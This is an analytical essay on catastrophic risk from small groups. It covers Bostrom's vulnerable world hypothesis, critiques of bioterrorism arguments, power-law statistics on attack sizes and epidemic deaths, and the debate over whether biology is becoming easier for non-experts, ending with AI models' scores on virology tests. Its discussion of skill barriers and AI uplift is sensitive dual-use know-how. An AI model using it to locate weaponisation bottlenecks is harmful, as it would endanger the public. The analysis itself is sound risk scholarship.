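Sotos's strict count also shows that N and s depend on each other. Nuclear weapon designs are comparatively well known, so counting everyone able to follow them would give a far larger N. But almost all of those people would fail because they couldn't get the material, so s would be tiny. Either count is legitimate, but combining the large N from a loose count with the high s from a strict one can inflate the answer by several orders of magnitude.

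### What the formula assumes

The table treats people's decisions as independent, but people imitate each other. Bostrom expected that one attack with an easily made weapon would give people everywhere the idea of another, which would raise p for all of them at once. A war or a new extremist movement might do the same, while a police crackdown would lower it.

Clustering can greatly reduce the chance of at least one try. Suppose the million people in the bottom row of the table belong to a thousand movements of a thousand members each, and the members of a movement either all act or all don't. If each movement has a one-in-a-million chance of acting in a given year, the chance of at least one try drops from 63% to 0.1%. The expected number of tries stays the same, because a movement that acts makes a thousand tries.

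The ten-year column also treats each year as independent. If willingness is a settled trait, a thousand people who did nothing this year will probably do nothing next year, and the risk grows mainly as new people acquire the skill. It matters little over one year, but a lot over fifty, whether p describes a rare kind of person or a rare mood that could come over many people.

Nobody knows p, either, and that uncertainty changes the result. Suppose p is equally likely to be two in a million or zero. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one try among a million people is 43%, compared with 63% if p were known to be one in a million, because there is a 50% chance that nobody is dangerous. Known differences between individuals have the opposite effect. Sotos pointed out that, for a given average, a mixture of safe and dangerous people raises the chance of at least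 one try above that of a uniform population.

Finally, the four numbers affect one another. A long scientific training might put off most people who want to kill. If so, skilled people are less willing than average, and N × p overstates the number of tries. Damage can also reduce the number of attackers. Sotos describes a 2013 model by Cooper in which each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. That implies an initial rate of about a thousand releases a year. Yet extinction takes 8,000 years on average, presumably because each disaster kills would-be attackers along with everyone else. A catastrophe short of extinction would still come almost immediately in this model.

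### Holm's reconstruction

Søren Holm set out the biological version of the argument in *The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”*. He thought its structure had hardly changed over the years, so he left the technology as an unknown, X:

- **P1:** There are evil people who want mass destruction.
- **P2:** Bioterrorism is one way to achieve it.
- **P3:** Technology X will make it easier for bioterrorists to make a dangerous pathogen.
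- **P4:** It will make this cheaper.
- **P5:** It will make it easier to hide from the authorities in the meantime.
- **C1:** So bioterrorists are likely to use technology X.
- **P6:** A significant bioterrorist attack would be a very bad thing.
- **C2:** So bioethicists ought to take this risk very seriously.

Holm accepted that such people exist, that they could use bioterrorism and that an attack would be very bad. But he was not convinced that new technology makes the work as easy, cheap and private as writers supposed. They had imagined a hobbyist who could carry out every stage in a suburban garage without falling ill or making anyone suspicious. Holm considered these abilities partly mythical.

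He also doubted that making an attack easier makes it likely, even if the technology does everything its critics fear. A numerical example supports him. Suppose an attack has five stages and the attacker has a one in ten chance of getting through each, so the chance of getting through all five is one in 100,000. If a technology makes one stage certain, the chance rises to one in 10,000. The attack is then ten times more likely to succeed, but it will still almost certainly fail.

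But a tenfold rise in the chance of success is also a tenfold rise in expected harm, and a few more such improvements would make success likely. Holm's objection shows that the three premises about technology do not establish the conclusion about likelihood, but the conclusion could still be true. Nobody can settle that without some idea of the actual numbers.

A risk can also be worth taking seriously without being likely. Holm compared bioterrorism with the lack of clean drinking water, which killed 842,000 people a year according to the figures he used, and argued that even 100,000 deaths a year from bioterrorism would leave it fairly low on the list of problems. But at his own threshold for catastrophe, around 750 million deaths, a yearly chance of one in a thousand amounts to 750,000 expected deaths a year. That is close to the toll from unsafe water, though few people would call such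 a chance likely. Holm accepted that a catastrophic risk would deserve more attention than most questions in bioethics, but denied that preventing it would justify every sacrifice.

### Would a smaller attack come first?

Holm also argued that a catastrophe at his threshold would have to happen before any major but lesser attack. If an attack killed a million people, governments would respond at once with regulation, surveillance and enforcement far beyond the "War on Terror" to make dangerous work difficult, expensive and conspicuous again. He thought it possible but not very likely that the catastrophe would come first.

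For weapons that do their damage once, this is persuasive. Someone who wanted to bring down civilisation with bombs would have to destroy a great many cities, or many people would have to destroy one each, and the authorities would have time to react after the first few. Bostrom agreed about the strength of the reaction. He thought that after the ruin of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. (He was less confident about dangers that give no such clear warning, where the will to act might never appear.)

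The objection is weaker for a contagious pathogen, because an attacker does not have to cause a small epidemic before causing a large one. If one successful release in ten grows into a pandemic, there is a one-in-ten chance that the first one does, with no earlier attack to frighten anybody into action. Bostrom imagined a harsher case, which he called "moderately easy bio-doom", in which five semi-skilled people working for a year could kill billions with a single release, so no smaller attack need come first. He thought civilisation would probably not last more than a few years in such a world.

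Failed attempts might give some warning, but one described in Holm's own article did not. Aum Shinrikyo tried to cause mass casualties with anthrax in 1993. The attacks failed so completely that they came to light only when the police investigated the cult after its sarin attack two years later.

Even when people notice a small attack, they may fix only part of the problem. After the anthrax letters of 2001, controlling access to dangerous pathogens became more important, and American institutions had to assess the suitability of staff who handle them. In 2019, however, Bostrom pointed out that there was still no global coordination, so a bad actor could look for a country with laxer rules. He also noted that the rules focused on samples of microbes, although information was increasingly the concern. Holm is probably right that a major attack would make the next one harder, but this would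 not protect against the first, which may be the one that matters if the agent is contagious.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The strongest later form of the argument is Bostrom's. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This condition has three parts:

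- **Limited policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve problems of global coordination, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
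- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the *apocalyptic residual*.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts for over a decade. The first would mean more than a billion deaths, which as a share of the population is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. An event that killed five million people would not qualify.

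Bostrom called the hypothesis an open question and thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. As a remedy he proposed far more effective policing and global governance, which can be judged separately from his description of the danger.

Bostrom's main illustration is a world of "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too. No government could have removed those materials from ordinary life, and some people would have used the discovery out of hatred, for extortion,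 or just to see what would happen.

Bostrom defines a *Type-1 vulnerability* as a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology is, the less easy it has to be. If one release can kill billions, a moderately difficult technique qualifies. If each use destroys only one city, the technique has to be easy enough for hundreds of people to use separately. A nuclear device that took five people a year to build might not qualify, since most cities would probably survive.

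He found it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. One in a million would have been nearly 8,000 people in 2019. If each of them could destroy a city, civilisation would not survive, however peaceful everyone else was. This estimate is a share of the population, not a yearly chance of acting, so it can't be used directly as p in the formula. The danger also depends on how many people in the residual have the necessary skill. If a thousand people had that skill and were a random sample of humanity, the chance that any of them belonged to a residual of one in a million would be about 0.1%.

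#### Would fewer destructive people help?

Bostrom argued that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only something like 5 or 10%, even though halving p in the formula halves the expected harm. His reason is that nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. If it let an average person kill at least a million people, it might about as easily let that person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could therefore be anything from one to many thousands, and halving the residual prevents disaster only if that number lies between the old size and the new one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 5 to 10% of the possibilities if the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude.

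The calculation is sound if almost everyone is capable of an attack, because there are then far more willing attackers than a disaster requires. If ten tries a year are expected, halving the number of willing people lowers the chance of at least one from almost 100% to 99.3%. If one try is expected every hundred years, halving that number cuts the yearly chance almost exactly in half. Bostrom recognised this for the early years of a technology, when only specialists in certain laboratories could use it and screening them could make a difference. His figure of 5 to 10% does not apply while capable people are still rare.

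In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objected to treating the residual as a fixed group. Its membership changes as people become radicalised or give up their beliefs, and he proposed that totalitarian governments and ideologies produce many of its members. If so, heavy surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to catch. His main example is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whose suffering during China's Cultural Revolution leads her to invite an alien invasion. A novel can show that the mechanism is conceivable, but not how common it is. The objection still exposes a gap in Bostrom's argument, since p may depend on the measures a government takes to lower s.

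#### Is the default condition the real problem?

Ćirković also thought that Bostrom should have started earlier, with how technologies come to be invented. Policing, global governance and the range of human motives matter only once a dangerous technology exists, and Bostrom's urn makes invention look like chance. Ćirković wanted researchers to map the possible technologies in advance, find the dangerous ones and leave them undeveloped. He wrote that a good mechanic doesn't replace the whole car because one part might fail.

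The analogy makes mapping dangerous inventions look easier than it is, because a mechanic works on a machine that somebody designed and that has broken down many times before. Ćirković admitted that the task might look too complex, but he put the burden of proof on those who call it impossible. A detailed map could also help people who want to cause harm. Still, Ćirković was right that the urn is a poor guide to policy if taken literally. Bostrom later supposed that the balls have textures that hint at their colour, so that people can slow down some lines of research and speed up protective ones.

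In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) pointed out a different problem with the default condition. Its first two parts define a type of civilisation mostly by what it lacks, which makes the condition very broad. No state has ever made serious crime virtually impossible, so the condition covers liberal democracies and police states alike. There is therefore no past or present society outside the condition to compare with the rest, and we cannot learn from history how much policing would be enough.

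#### What "easy nukes" can prove

The thought experiment shows that safety from nuclear terrorism has depended partly on a fact of physics that nobody chose, but it doesn't show that another discovery of this kind remains to be made. Nielsen thought the fact that nobody has yet stumbled on an easily made weapon and wiped everyone out was some evidence against dangers that could arise by accident, but little evidence against those people look for. Even over billions of years, random processes produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas someone who understands the science can go straight to the dangerous ones.

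Expert intuition is a poor guide here too. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. A whole civilisation could make the same mistake, because a long record of safety is weak evidence about dangers that become possible only with new knowledge. Nielsen illustrated this with an imaginary planet that had a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, and whose inhabitants had never seen a fire. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a blaze that consumed everything in its path. Nielsen had made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example does not depend on the details.

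The hypothesis is hard to test for the same reason. It concerns all the technologies that people might ever develop, and even if a disaster happened, that would not prove it had been nearly inevitable. Nielsen contrasted it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. He thought most people assumed something like this without arguing for it, and he regarded the two hypotheses as ends of a range. He had also once assumed that the laws of physics and the existing level of technology would determine whether a simple technique for causing a catastrophe exists, but he came to think this was too simple. Whether a molecule can start a pandemic also depends on the immune systems it encounters, and fire is far less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade.

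## What it means to say the harm is unbounded

People who warn about small groups often describe the possible damage as unlimited. In the formula above, that is a claim about D, the number of deaths if an attempt succeeds, and it can mean at least four things:

- The attacker's own resources set no limit, because the harm copies itself.
- Nobody knows what the upper limit is.
- The harm is heavy-tailed, so rare, very large events account for much of the total.
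- The most that a small group can do rises over time.

None of these means infinite harm, since no attack can kill more people than are alive.

The argument about small groups depends on the maximum death toll rising into the millions. A rise from 300 to 3,000 would be very bad but not catastrophic in the sense used here. Self-copying is the best reason anyone has given for expecting a rise to millions, because it would let people with modest means do far more harm than they could do directly. Ignorance of the limit is a weaker reason, since an unknown limit may turn out to be low. A heavy tail is neither necessary nor sufficient for the argument. If every successful attack killed exactly two million people, the argument would still work even though there would be no tail. And a process can have a heavy tail without having changed for decades.

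### Harm that copies itself

Joy's contrast between a bomb, which explodes once, and something that replicates is about what the attacker has to supply. Killing twice as many people with bombs generally takes more material, money and help. But if each case of an infection leads to two more, the twentieth round has about a million new cases and the thirty-third would have more than eight billion, with no further work by the attacker. Joy knew about replication from his work on computer networks, where he thought it could at worst disable a machine or bring down a network. He thought the newer technologies could do their damage in the physical world.

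Real outbreaks stop well before everyone is infected. People who recover or receive a vaccine often become immune, at least for a while. If each case infects two people on average when no one is immune, it infects only one once half the population is immune, and the outbreak then begins to shrink. People also begin to stay at home or avoid crowds, and health workers isolate patients, trace contacts and give treatments. *A novel geo-hierarchical population mobility model for spatial spreading of resurgent epidemics* says it is safe to assume that the large epidemics of recent decades infected less than a tenth of the population. However, its Covid-19 figures cover only 2020, and the virus later infected most people in many countries.

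Even a limit of one tenth of the world's population would allow a catastrophe. That is about 800 million people, and if one in a hundred of them died, eight million people would be dead. Self-copying leaves some limits in place, but it makes the outcome depend less on the attacker's resources and more on how susceptible everyone else is and how quickly they respond.

### The size of terrorist attacks

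Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, found that the death tolls of terrorist attacks roughly follow a *power law*, in which the frequency of events of size x is proportional to x^(−α). Each tenfold increase in size reduces the frequency by the same factor, which α determines. Human heights, by contrast, cluster around an average, and nobody is ten times taller than anybody else. If American heights followed a power law with about the same average, nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

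Clauset and colleagues used a database of more than 28,000 attacks between 1968 and June 2006, of which 9,101 had killed somebody. The average toll was about four deaths and the largest was 2,749, in New York on September 11 (the database counts each city separately). For the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people, they estimated an exponent of 2.38 for deaths, with a standard error of 0.06. They excluded smaller attacks from this estimate because those did not fit the curve. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), Clauset and Woodard used 13,274 deadly attacks up to 2007 and reported an exponent of 2.4 for those that killed at least ten people.

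To compare attacks of *at least* a given size, subtract one from the exponent. At 2.4, attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are 10^1.4, or about 25, times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100. They are also about ten times deadlier, so each tenfold step adds about 40% as many expected deaths as the step below it. For attacks that kill at least ten people, the expected deaths divide up like this:

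| Deaths in one attack | Share of all expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 60% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 24% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 10% |
| More than 10,000 | 6% |

At an exponent of 2, each step would add as much as the one below it, and the total would grow without limit. A power law therefore has a finite mean only if its exponent exceeds 2, and a finite variance, the usual measure of how widely results scatter, only if its exponent exceeds 3. Terrorism's exponent is 2.4, so its mean is finite but its variance is infinite. The average toll eventually settles, but one enormous attack can shift it considerably.

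"Infinite" here describes the fitted curve. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that any actual list of events has a finite average. If the curve's mean is infinite, that average is a poor guide to the next list, because occasionally a huge event will outweigh all the earlier ones. The largest event also tends to grow as the list gets longer. With an exponent of 2.4, ten times as many attacks should produce a largest attack about five times as deadly. A new record is therefore weak evidence that technology has raised the maximum, because records would occasionally be broken even if nothing had changed.

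The attacks up to 2006 gave little sign of such a change. Severe attacks came about every seven days on average from 1977 to 1997 and about every five days from 1998 to 2006, a small difference given how much the intervals varied. Clauset and colleagues concluded that recent terrorism was not fundamentally new in its frequency or severity. By contrast, Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, wrote in a 2013 paper published by Lawfare, a national security law website, that "the curve of cost versus lethality has turned rapidly downward", by many orders of magnitude in a generation. He was writing about what people could do, and a capability that nobody has used would not appear in a list of past attacks.

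#### Why the pattern might arise

Clauset and colleagues suggested a simple explanation. Suppose each extra month of planning doubles the number of people a plot could kill but halves its chance of surviving, because the police find the plotters or the plotters give up. Attacks at least twice as deadly will then be half as common, which gives an exponent of 2. If the state is slightly better at stopping plots than that, the exponent will be slightly above 2, as it is in the data. They called this a toy model, and other processes can produce the same curve.

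Other researchers have studied wars and insurgencies, often with a model in which fighters repeatedly form groups that merge and break up. *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics* (2023) reports an exponent of 2.54 for the Colombian conflict from 1989 to 2018. *Simple fusion-fission quantifies Israel-Palestine violence and suggests multi-adversary solution* (2024) gives values broadly between 2.0 and 2.5 for Israel and Palestine, but cites a range from 1.37 to 5.21 for conflicts and terrorism around the world. No single law describes all such violence, because the mean is infinite at the low end of that range and very large events hardly affect it at the high end. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) considers only power laws, because the model of merging groups predicts one. Its results therefore cannot show whether another curve would fit better.

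#### How far the curve can be trusted

In 2007 Clauset and colleagues rejected the *log-normal*, a curve that also has a heavy tail but eventually falls faster than a power law. Five years later, Clauset and Woodard found that it described the larger attacks about as well as the power law did. They used several curves to estimate the chance that at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 would be as deadly as the one on New York. The log-normal gave 11% and the power law 30 to 35%, depending on how they fitted it. On either estimate, an attack that deadly was not extremely unlikely. But curves that give similar estimates at 3,000 deaths can differ enormously at a million, and there has been no attack on that scale to test them against.

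Clauset and Woodard also treated attacks as independent draws from a process that stays the same. Paddock (2013) reported in *Editorial*, the introduction to the journal's discussion of their work, that other statisticians had questioned this assumption. One reply, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), raised a problem with predicting rare events from history alone. Clauset and Woodard themselves thought the assumption was unlikely to hold in the long term, since technology and politics change.

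Extending the curve to a million deaths is still useful. There were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year in 2007, and roughly 8% of deadly attacks killed at least ten people. At an exponent of 2.4, one in ten million of these larger attacks would kill a million people, or about one every 60,000 years. This estimate is unreliable because it applies the curve to an attack more than 300 times deadlier than any in the data. But it does show that a heavy tail alone doesn't make such an attack likely this century. Anyone who expects one must think that the process behind the attacks will change.

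Chemical and biological attacks have a much heavier tail in the same data, with an exponent of 1.5 for people killed or injured. On that curve, an attack with a million casualties would happen about once in 2,000 years. But the database had only 19 such attacks, and moving the exponent by one standard error changes the interval to about 130 years or about 32,000 years. Clauset and colleagues also warned that the recorded toll of the largest attack, the Tokyo sarin attack, was too high. The record of attacks therefore provides almost no usable estimate for the weapons that matter most to this dispute.

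### Epidemics have a heavier tail

Natural epidemics offer more evidence about harm that spreads. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The Black Death accounts for almost 40% of all the deaths, whereas the attack on New York accounts for about 7% of the deaths in the terrorism data of 2007. On the scale used above, the exponent for epidemics is about 1.6, so the mean number of deaths per epidemic appears to be infinite.

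They capped deaths at the world's population, then 7.7 billion, which makes the mean finite instead of infinite. For epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, they estimated an average of 20 million deaths, compared with 14 million in the historical record. The estimate is higher because the largest possible epidemics have probably not happened yet.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same list and found that a log-normal could explain it equally well. A log-normal has a finite mean but no upper limit. Corral also noted that the list is full of gaps, with only one epidemic between 735 and 1485. The disagreement is about how fast the tail falls at the very end, and a log-normal is still heavy-tailed. By the figures Corral used, the Black Death killed about 35% of the people alive at the time.

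Self-copying helps explain why epidemics vary so much in size. If two outbreaks double every week until something stops them, one that lasts ten weeks longer than the other becomes about a thousand times larger. This supports Joy's point about replication, but only for natural epidemics. They show how many people a disease can kill once it is spreading, but not whether a small group could make such a disease or start an epidemic.

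### Kelly's theorem

In 2012, the technology writer Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, proposed a theorem: "The power of an individual to kill others has not increased over time." It appeared in *Myth of the Lone Villain*, a post on his blog The Technium that he later updated for AI. Kelly asked weapons experts how many people one person could kill alone, and they answered several hundred, whether the method was old or new. He found no example of one person killing more than hundreds.

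Kelly suspected the same was true per head for teams. The 19 hijackers of September 11 killed about 3,000 people, or roughly 150 each, and the ratio is much lower if it includes al-Qaeda's leaders and supporters. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people. He put the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki at between 100,000 and 400,000, or about one to three per employee.

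Kelly argued that more powerful technology takes more people to build and operate, and that the more people an attacker has to recruit, the more resistance the plan meets. He therefore doubted that a rogue scientist could produce a deadly infection alone, since the work would need money and many clever people. This is the strongest part of his case because it gives a reason why the ceiling might continue to hold, which a list of past killers would not.

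The Manhattan Project is a poor test of the theorem, though, because most of those 130,000 people were needed to create a new industry. Once the bombs existed, a crew of about a dozen flew each one to its target. Inventing something can take far more people than using it later. Kelly partly concedes this when he writes that a person cannot make complex technology without the infrastructure of a society, "at least in the beginning". Joy and Rees worried about the later stage, when companies have made a difficult technique routine.

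None of Kelly's examples involves harm that spreads by itself, either. After a pathogen is released, infected people can pass it on without knowing or agreeing to it, so the number of deaths no longer depends on recruiting people who might refuse. Kelly's argument still applies to the work before a release, which may well be hard enough to stop nearly everyone. But his ratio of killed to killers cannot show how many people would die if somebody succeeded.

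A past maximum doesn't cap a process that is changing. In July 1945, no air raid in history had involved one aircraft destroying a city with one bomb, but this happened at Hiroshima the next month. There is also a little evidence against a simple link between the number of helpers and the number of deaths. Clauset and Woodard report that the power-law pattern in terrorist attacks seems not to depend on the size or experience of the organisation responsible. That doesn't refute Kelly, because an organisation's membership is not the number of people who worked on a particular attack.

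Torres made the opposite claim in the Nautilus article *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019), writing that fewer and fewer people are needed to kill a given number. "Omniviolence" is the political scientist Daniel Deudney's word for what could result if anyone can attack anyone, anywhere. The article's example of mass killing is hypothetical, whereas Kelly had real cases, although they don't prove what future technology will allow. Torres also conceded that attacking technologies might lag behind defensive ones.

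#### If AI replaces the helpers

In his update, Kelly accepts that cheap, superhuman AI may be able to do the work of the hundreds of people a lone villain would otherwise need. But he says society could then use the same AI to identify and block the villain.

This gives up much of the theorem. Kelly originally expected the ceiling to hold because helpers might refuse to take part or go to the police, and that reason disappears if software can replace them. The theorem then becomes a prediction about a contest between attack and defence, much like Kurzweil's. Defenders would have advantages, including far more computing power and money, and lawful access to laboratories and hospitals. But even if both sides had the same AI, an attacker could choose one moment and one weakness, while defenders would have to watch many places at once, and vaccines would still take time to make. The outcome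 would depend on which side could turn advice into physical results sooner, which the theorem does not address.

### Deaths and money

Attackers can multiply financial losses far more easily than deaths. In *Foreign Policy*, Homer-Dixon gave a millionfold ratio of financial loss to cost for the September 11 attacks, which killed about 150 people per hijacker.

Homer-Dixon estimated the loss at a trillion dollars, of which he counted $30 billion or more as direct losses. He guessed that the attack itself cost a few hundred thousand dollars. If it cost $300,000, the direct losses alone were about 100,000 times the outlay. The rest depended on fear, which spreads from person to person a little like an infection. But share prices can recover, as they did within a day of the London bombings of July 2005. The economists Gaibulloev and Sandler reviewed the research and found that terrorism has little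 or no effect on economic growth except in small countries that suffer a great deal of it. Tourism and foreign investment can fall, but only for a time, and some of the activity moves to other parts of the economy. An attacker therefore cannot count on causing a millionfold loss.

A high ratio of financial damage to cost also does not imply a high ratio of deaths to cost. Sandler, Arce and Enders reported in *Terrorism Assessment* that the materials for a suicide attack may cost as little as $150 and that such an attack kills twelve people on average, or about $12 per death. September 11 cost roughly $100 per death, again assuming a total cost of $300,000. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers only materials and the second covers the whole operation, but it does not suggest that larger conventional attacks cost less per death. A contagious disease could be an exception,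 because the attacker would pay nothing for each additional infection.

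## How many people have both the skill and the motive

A contagious disease could kill far more people than its maker could reach directly, but a deliberate catastrophe requires someone who has the capability, opportunity and motive to cause it. *Capability* means skill, money and equipment. *Opportunity* means access to the necessary materials and a place to work long enough without interference. *Motive* is the wish to cause mass harm. The number that matters is therefore how many people have all three at once.

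The number of people with both the skill and the motive can be tiny even when many people are capable and many others are hostile. Suppose 100,000 people have the capability and the opportunity, and one adult in a million wants to cause mass harm. If that motive is as common among capable people as among everyone else, the expected number with both is 0.1, or about a one in ten chance that such a person exists. If the motive is a tenth as common among capable people, the chance falls to about one in a hundred. The chance could also be higher than one in ten, because someone who already wants to cause mass harm may learn the skill. An estimate therefore requires some idea of how much the two groups overlap, in addition to counts of biologists and extremists.

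In the 2000s, most of the argument was about skill.

### The case that biology was getting easier

Rob Carlson was an early leader of synthetic biology, a field that tries to make living things easier to engineer. In 2003 he called the "proliferation of skills" in biology "inevitable", as Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris report in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014). Chyba and Greninger (2004), in *Biotechnology and Bioterrorism*, similarly predicted that advances in the field would almost inevitably put "greater destructive power in the hands of smaller groups". They meant only groups of "the technically competent", people skilled enough to use what scientists publish.

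Much of Chyba and Greninger's evidence was about speed. The team that synthesised poliovirus in 2002 took three years, but in 2003 another American team made a virus with a genome of similar length in two weeks. The American biotechnology industry had also doubled in size between 1993 and 1999, and China had some 20,000 people working in 200 biotechnology laboratories. Chyba and Greninger thought the trend could not be stopped because the benefits for medicine, farming and business were so large. They saw no bottleneck in biology comparable to the production of nuclear material.

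In *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control*, Chyba added that DNA synthesis had become more than 500 times faster between 1990 and 2000. By comparison, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip every 18 months produces about a hundredfold increase in ten years. He also thought that automation and ready-made kits were reducing the need for tacit knowledge. At a ten-week event in 2004, undergraduates used standard biological parts from a database, and a senior observer said they "did world-class work, yet their level of training was embryonic".

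Most of this evidence is about experts working faster. A team that cuts a job from three years to two weeks hasn't necessarily enabled anyone new to do it. Chyba wrote that, for the time being, a biological "hacker" would still have to be a sophisticated scientist. He expected this to change, and compared the people who might come next to "script kiddies", who cannot write a computer virus themselves but release one they have found online.

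Older techniques provide better evidence that ordinary people can catch up. Tucker (2011), in *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?*, wrote that several genetic-engineering methods more than twenty years old had spread widely among scientists, and that by then undergraduates and some advanced high-school students could use a few of them. People in the debate call this *de-skilling*. The American researchers Mukunda, Oye and Mohr warned in 2009 that synthetic biologists were deliberately pursuing it through "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge".

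### Skill that nobody writes down

The sceptics thought this assault had made little progress. Tucker, who set out both positions, divided tacit knowledge into two kinds. Personal tacit knowledge is what one researcher learns by practice or from a teacher, and it fades without use. Communal tacit knowledge is spread across a team whose members know different things, so it is hard to move to another laboratory.

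Kathleen Vogel, who studies how scientists work, interviewed the team behind the poliovirus experiment. She reports in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* that the researchers could buy most of what they needed fairly easily, but one preparation they had to make themselves held them up. The experiment worked only after they learned to judge by look and feel when the preparation was ready. Other people had the written instructions and free access to the materials, but they failed to repeat the experiment because they lacked that sense of timing. In further interviews, described by NC State University, Vogel found that experienced specialists often had trouble reproducing results in their own fields. It is therefore hard to believe that a beginner could reproduce an experiment just by following a journal article.

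Vogel contrasted two models of how biotechnology develops. In the "biotech revolution" model, techniques improve steadily or exponentially, and anyone can soon use them. In the "biotech evolution" model, which Vogel preferred, progress also depends on institutions, money and local working conditions, and is slow and uneven. Case studies of commercial biotechnology, some of which followed a product for 20 or 30 years, found that an innovation typically took 35 years to become useful. The firms studied had money and lawful access to everything they needed, and many still struggled.

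Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied weapons programmes instead of laboratories. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she argued from the American and Soviet programmes that success depended not only on gathering the right information and experts, but also on how managers organised the work and whether people shared what they knew. Smaller programmes, including those of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, faced the same problems. Secrecy made these problems worse, because people who have to hide their work from one another cannot easily learn from one another. According to the publisher's summary of her 2015 book, also titled *Barriers to Bioweapons*, such programmes rarely achieved the expected results, however much governments spent.

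Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert at the University of Maryland, mainly attacked the official assessments. His *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) pointed out that the US government had appropriated almost $30 billion against bioterrorism within four years with virtually no analysis of the threat. A review of his earlier book in *Issues in Science and Technology* reports his view that people had "grossly and irresponsibly exaggerated" the danger of a catastrophic attack. When a leading biosecurity expert called bioterrorism one of the most pressing problems on the planet, Leitenberg answered "No. Absolutely not" in the Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006). He had a good point about the missing analysis, but its absence doesn't show that the threat was small.

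### What the evidence on skill can bear

Both sides cited students as evidence. Chyba was impressed by what undergraduates could do in ten weeks, and the competition that followed, iGEM, had grown to 118 teams from 26 countries by 2010. Jefferson and colleagues gave a less impressive picture, drawing on researchers who had spent time with such teams. Senior academics gave the students a lot of guidance. Students who already had biological training did most of the daily laboratory work, and one who had hoped to learn it gave up after a few weeks because there was not enough time. Many of the supposedly standard parts did not work reliably. So students can do advanced work when experienced people choose the problem, supply the laboratory and help when something goes wrong, but a hostile loner would have to do without most of that support.

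Vogel's examples have a weakness too, because the poliovirus and bacterial genome projects were the first of their kind, and first attempts are usually harder than later ones. The two-week synthesis of 2003 suggests that some of the difficulty disappeared quickly, at least for experts with the best equipment. State weapons programmes are also an imperfect guide to what small groups can do. Governments wanted large stocks and dependable weapons, while Chyba and Greninger thought that a contagious agent might spare terrorists some of the work of spreading it. But the Soviet programme had tens of thousands of staff and state protection, and some of its goals still proved too difficult.

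De-skilling happens unevenly, and people have often predicted it too early. Tucker cites the historian Helen Anne Curry, who found that promoters of plant breeding in the mid-twentieth century expected new methods of producing mutations to reach amateur gardeners. The methods yielded new roses and orchids, but the predicted de-skilling never happened. Jefferson and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the price of synthetic DNA had fallen a great deal over two decades but had more or less stalled after 2008. Carlson himself was among those who explained why investment might be too low to bring it down much further.

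The number of capable people depends more on the hardest remaining step than on the average one. If kits and machines simplify nine steps out of ten but the last still takes years of practice, that number barely changes. If somebody then simplifies the last step, it may jump. A long period when little seems to change is therefore consistent with either a lasting barrier or one that is about to give way. Biologists at a workshop that Jefferson and colleagues held in 2014 compared their field with aviation, where engineers build aeroplanes from standard parts, yet an ordinary member of the public still can't build one and fly it. The comparison is a fair answer to the idea that standard parts make everything easy, but it depends on the builder having no expert at hand to answer questions. Language models might be able to do part of that expert's job.

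### Test scores and uplift

By 2025, AI models were scoring very high on written biology tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure from an earlier study.

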